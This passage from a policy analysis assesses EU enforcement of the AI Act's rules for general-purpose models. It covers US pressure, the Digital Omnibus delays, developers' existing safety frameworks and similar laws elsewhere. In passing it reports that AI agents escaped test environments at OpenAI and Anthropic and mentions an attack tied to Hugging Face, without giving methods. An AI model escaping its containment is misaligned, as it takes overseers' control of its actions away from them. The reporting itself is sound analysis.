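Critics also doubt the Commission's will to act. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The same newsletter summarises a September *New York Times* investigation, which found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act and that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate more heavily.

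The EU has postponed other parts of the law through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which delayed the main rules for high-risk systems, such as some hiring software, until 2027 and 2028. The Commission's original proposal tied the delay to whether technical standards were ready. Lawfare points out that the delay did not affect the powers over GPAI models. It is therefore weak evidence that the EU will be lenient with frontier developers, although it does show that the EU is willing to give companies more time.

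The Commission denies that it has been passive. Regnier said in September that it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control and that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Virkkunen told the press in October that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, though she suspected that such warnings could be marketing. Regnier has also claimed that the Act is "fully enforced", which is fair as a description of the Commission's powers over GPAI models but wrong for the postponed rules.

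American pressure may also be making the Commission cautious. In August 2025 the Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. The same month, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's law on online platforms, from entering the United States. The tariff threat and the entry ban were mainly about taxes and platforms, but the Commission could reasonably expect similar treatment if it fined OpenAI.

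It is hard to show that this pressure has changed how the Commission enforces the AI Act. The Commission began enforcement on schedule, questioned two of the most prominent American developers and spoke openly about recalls. But it had not opened a formal case more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The disputed legal basis and the small staff could explain that delay even if pressure from Washington had no effect.

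Eight American companies have signed the whole Code, although the US government objected to it. The government did not order them to refuse.

### What developers had already done

Much of the Code describes things the leading developers were already doing when experts started drafting it in autumn 2024. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out tests and safeguards for increasingly capable models, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

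| What the Code or the Act requires | Practice beforehand | What the EU probably added |
|---|---|---|
| A written framework for severe risks | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each published one | A legal reason to keep and follow it |
| Safety tests before release | All three ran tests and published results | More consistent coverage of risks |
| A report on each model for a regulator, including its internal use | Developers chose what to share with governments | A new document, which mostly stays confidential |
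| Incident reports to the AI Office | Developers decided whether to disclose incidents | OpenAI's filings in Brussels |
| A public summary of training data | Developers kept most of this secret | Some disclosure, but many gaps |

Meta refused to sign the Code, but it had published its own framework for frontier risks in February 2025, five months before the Code came out. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all promised to publish such frameworks. That voluntary promise explains the frameworks better than the Code does.

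xAI is a more plausible case of EU influence. It had published only a draft framework before it signed the safety chapter at the end of July 2025, and it released a fuller version about three weeks later. The timing suggests that the Code may have helped. But xAI was already late in keeping its Seoul promise, and critics had been complaining about the delay.

The summary of training data is a stricter test of the EU's influence, since developers had little reason of their own to publish one. A summary on a public website is useful to authors in Canada as well as France, so it could have an effect far outside the EU. Euractiv reported in August that many developers had provided only cursory information or none. California has required similar disclosures since January 2026, so it will be harder to credit the EU with any improvement.

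If OpenAI and Anthropic now run their tests in more secure environments because agents escaped, customers and bystanders everywhere will also benefit. The Commission asked about this, but the companies faced other pressure too. The US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI on the day Virkkunen discussed the EU's requests in Dublin, and sent similar demands to Anthropic, as Bot Mutiny reported. A legal nonprofit has also sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the attack. The companies had commercial reasons to act as well, because a developer that can't contain its models will struggle to sell them to banks. Isolating the EU's effect would require a change that only the Commission asked for.

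### Laws that resemble the Code

The American laws closest to the Code are California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. SB 53 was more plausibly based on an earlier California bill and the developers' own frameworks than on the Code. The earlier bill, which would have required safety plans, passed the legislature in August 2024, before work on the Code began, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53's drafters could still have borrowed from the Code, which the Commission published two months before the legislature passed SB 53. New York's legislators modeled the RAISE Act on SB 53 rather than the Code.

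South Korea's AI Basic Act also requires developers of very large models to assess and reduce risks. The South Korean parliament passed it in December 2024, when the Code was an early draft. Legislators may have learned from the AI Act, which the EU had adopted that spring, but they could not have copied the finished Code.

The EU has sought international agreement rather than relying on others to copy its rules. Virkkunen says it is pursuing common rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, though she has acknowledged that Washington opposes international regulation. According to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises, EU officials hope the Democrats' victory in the November congressional elections will make an agreement easier.
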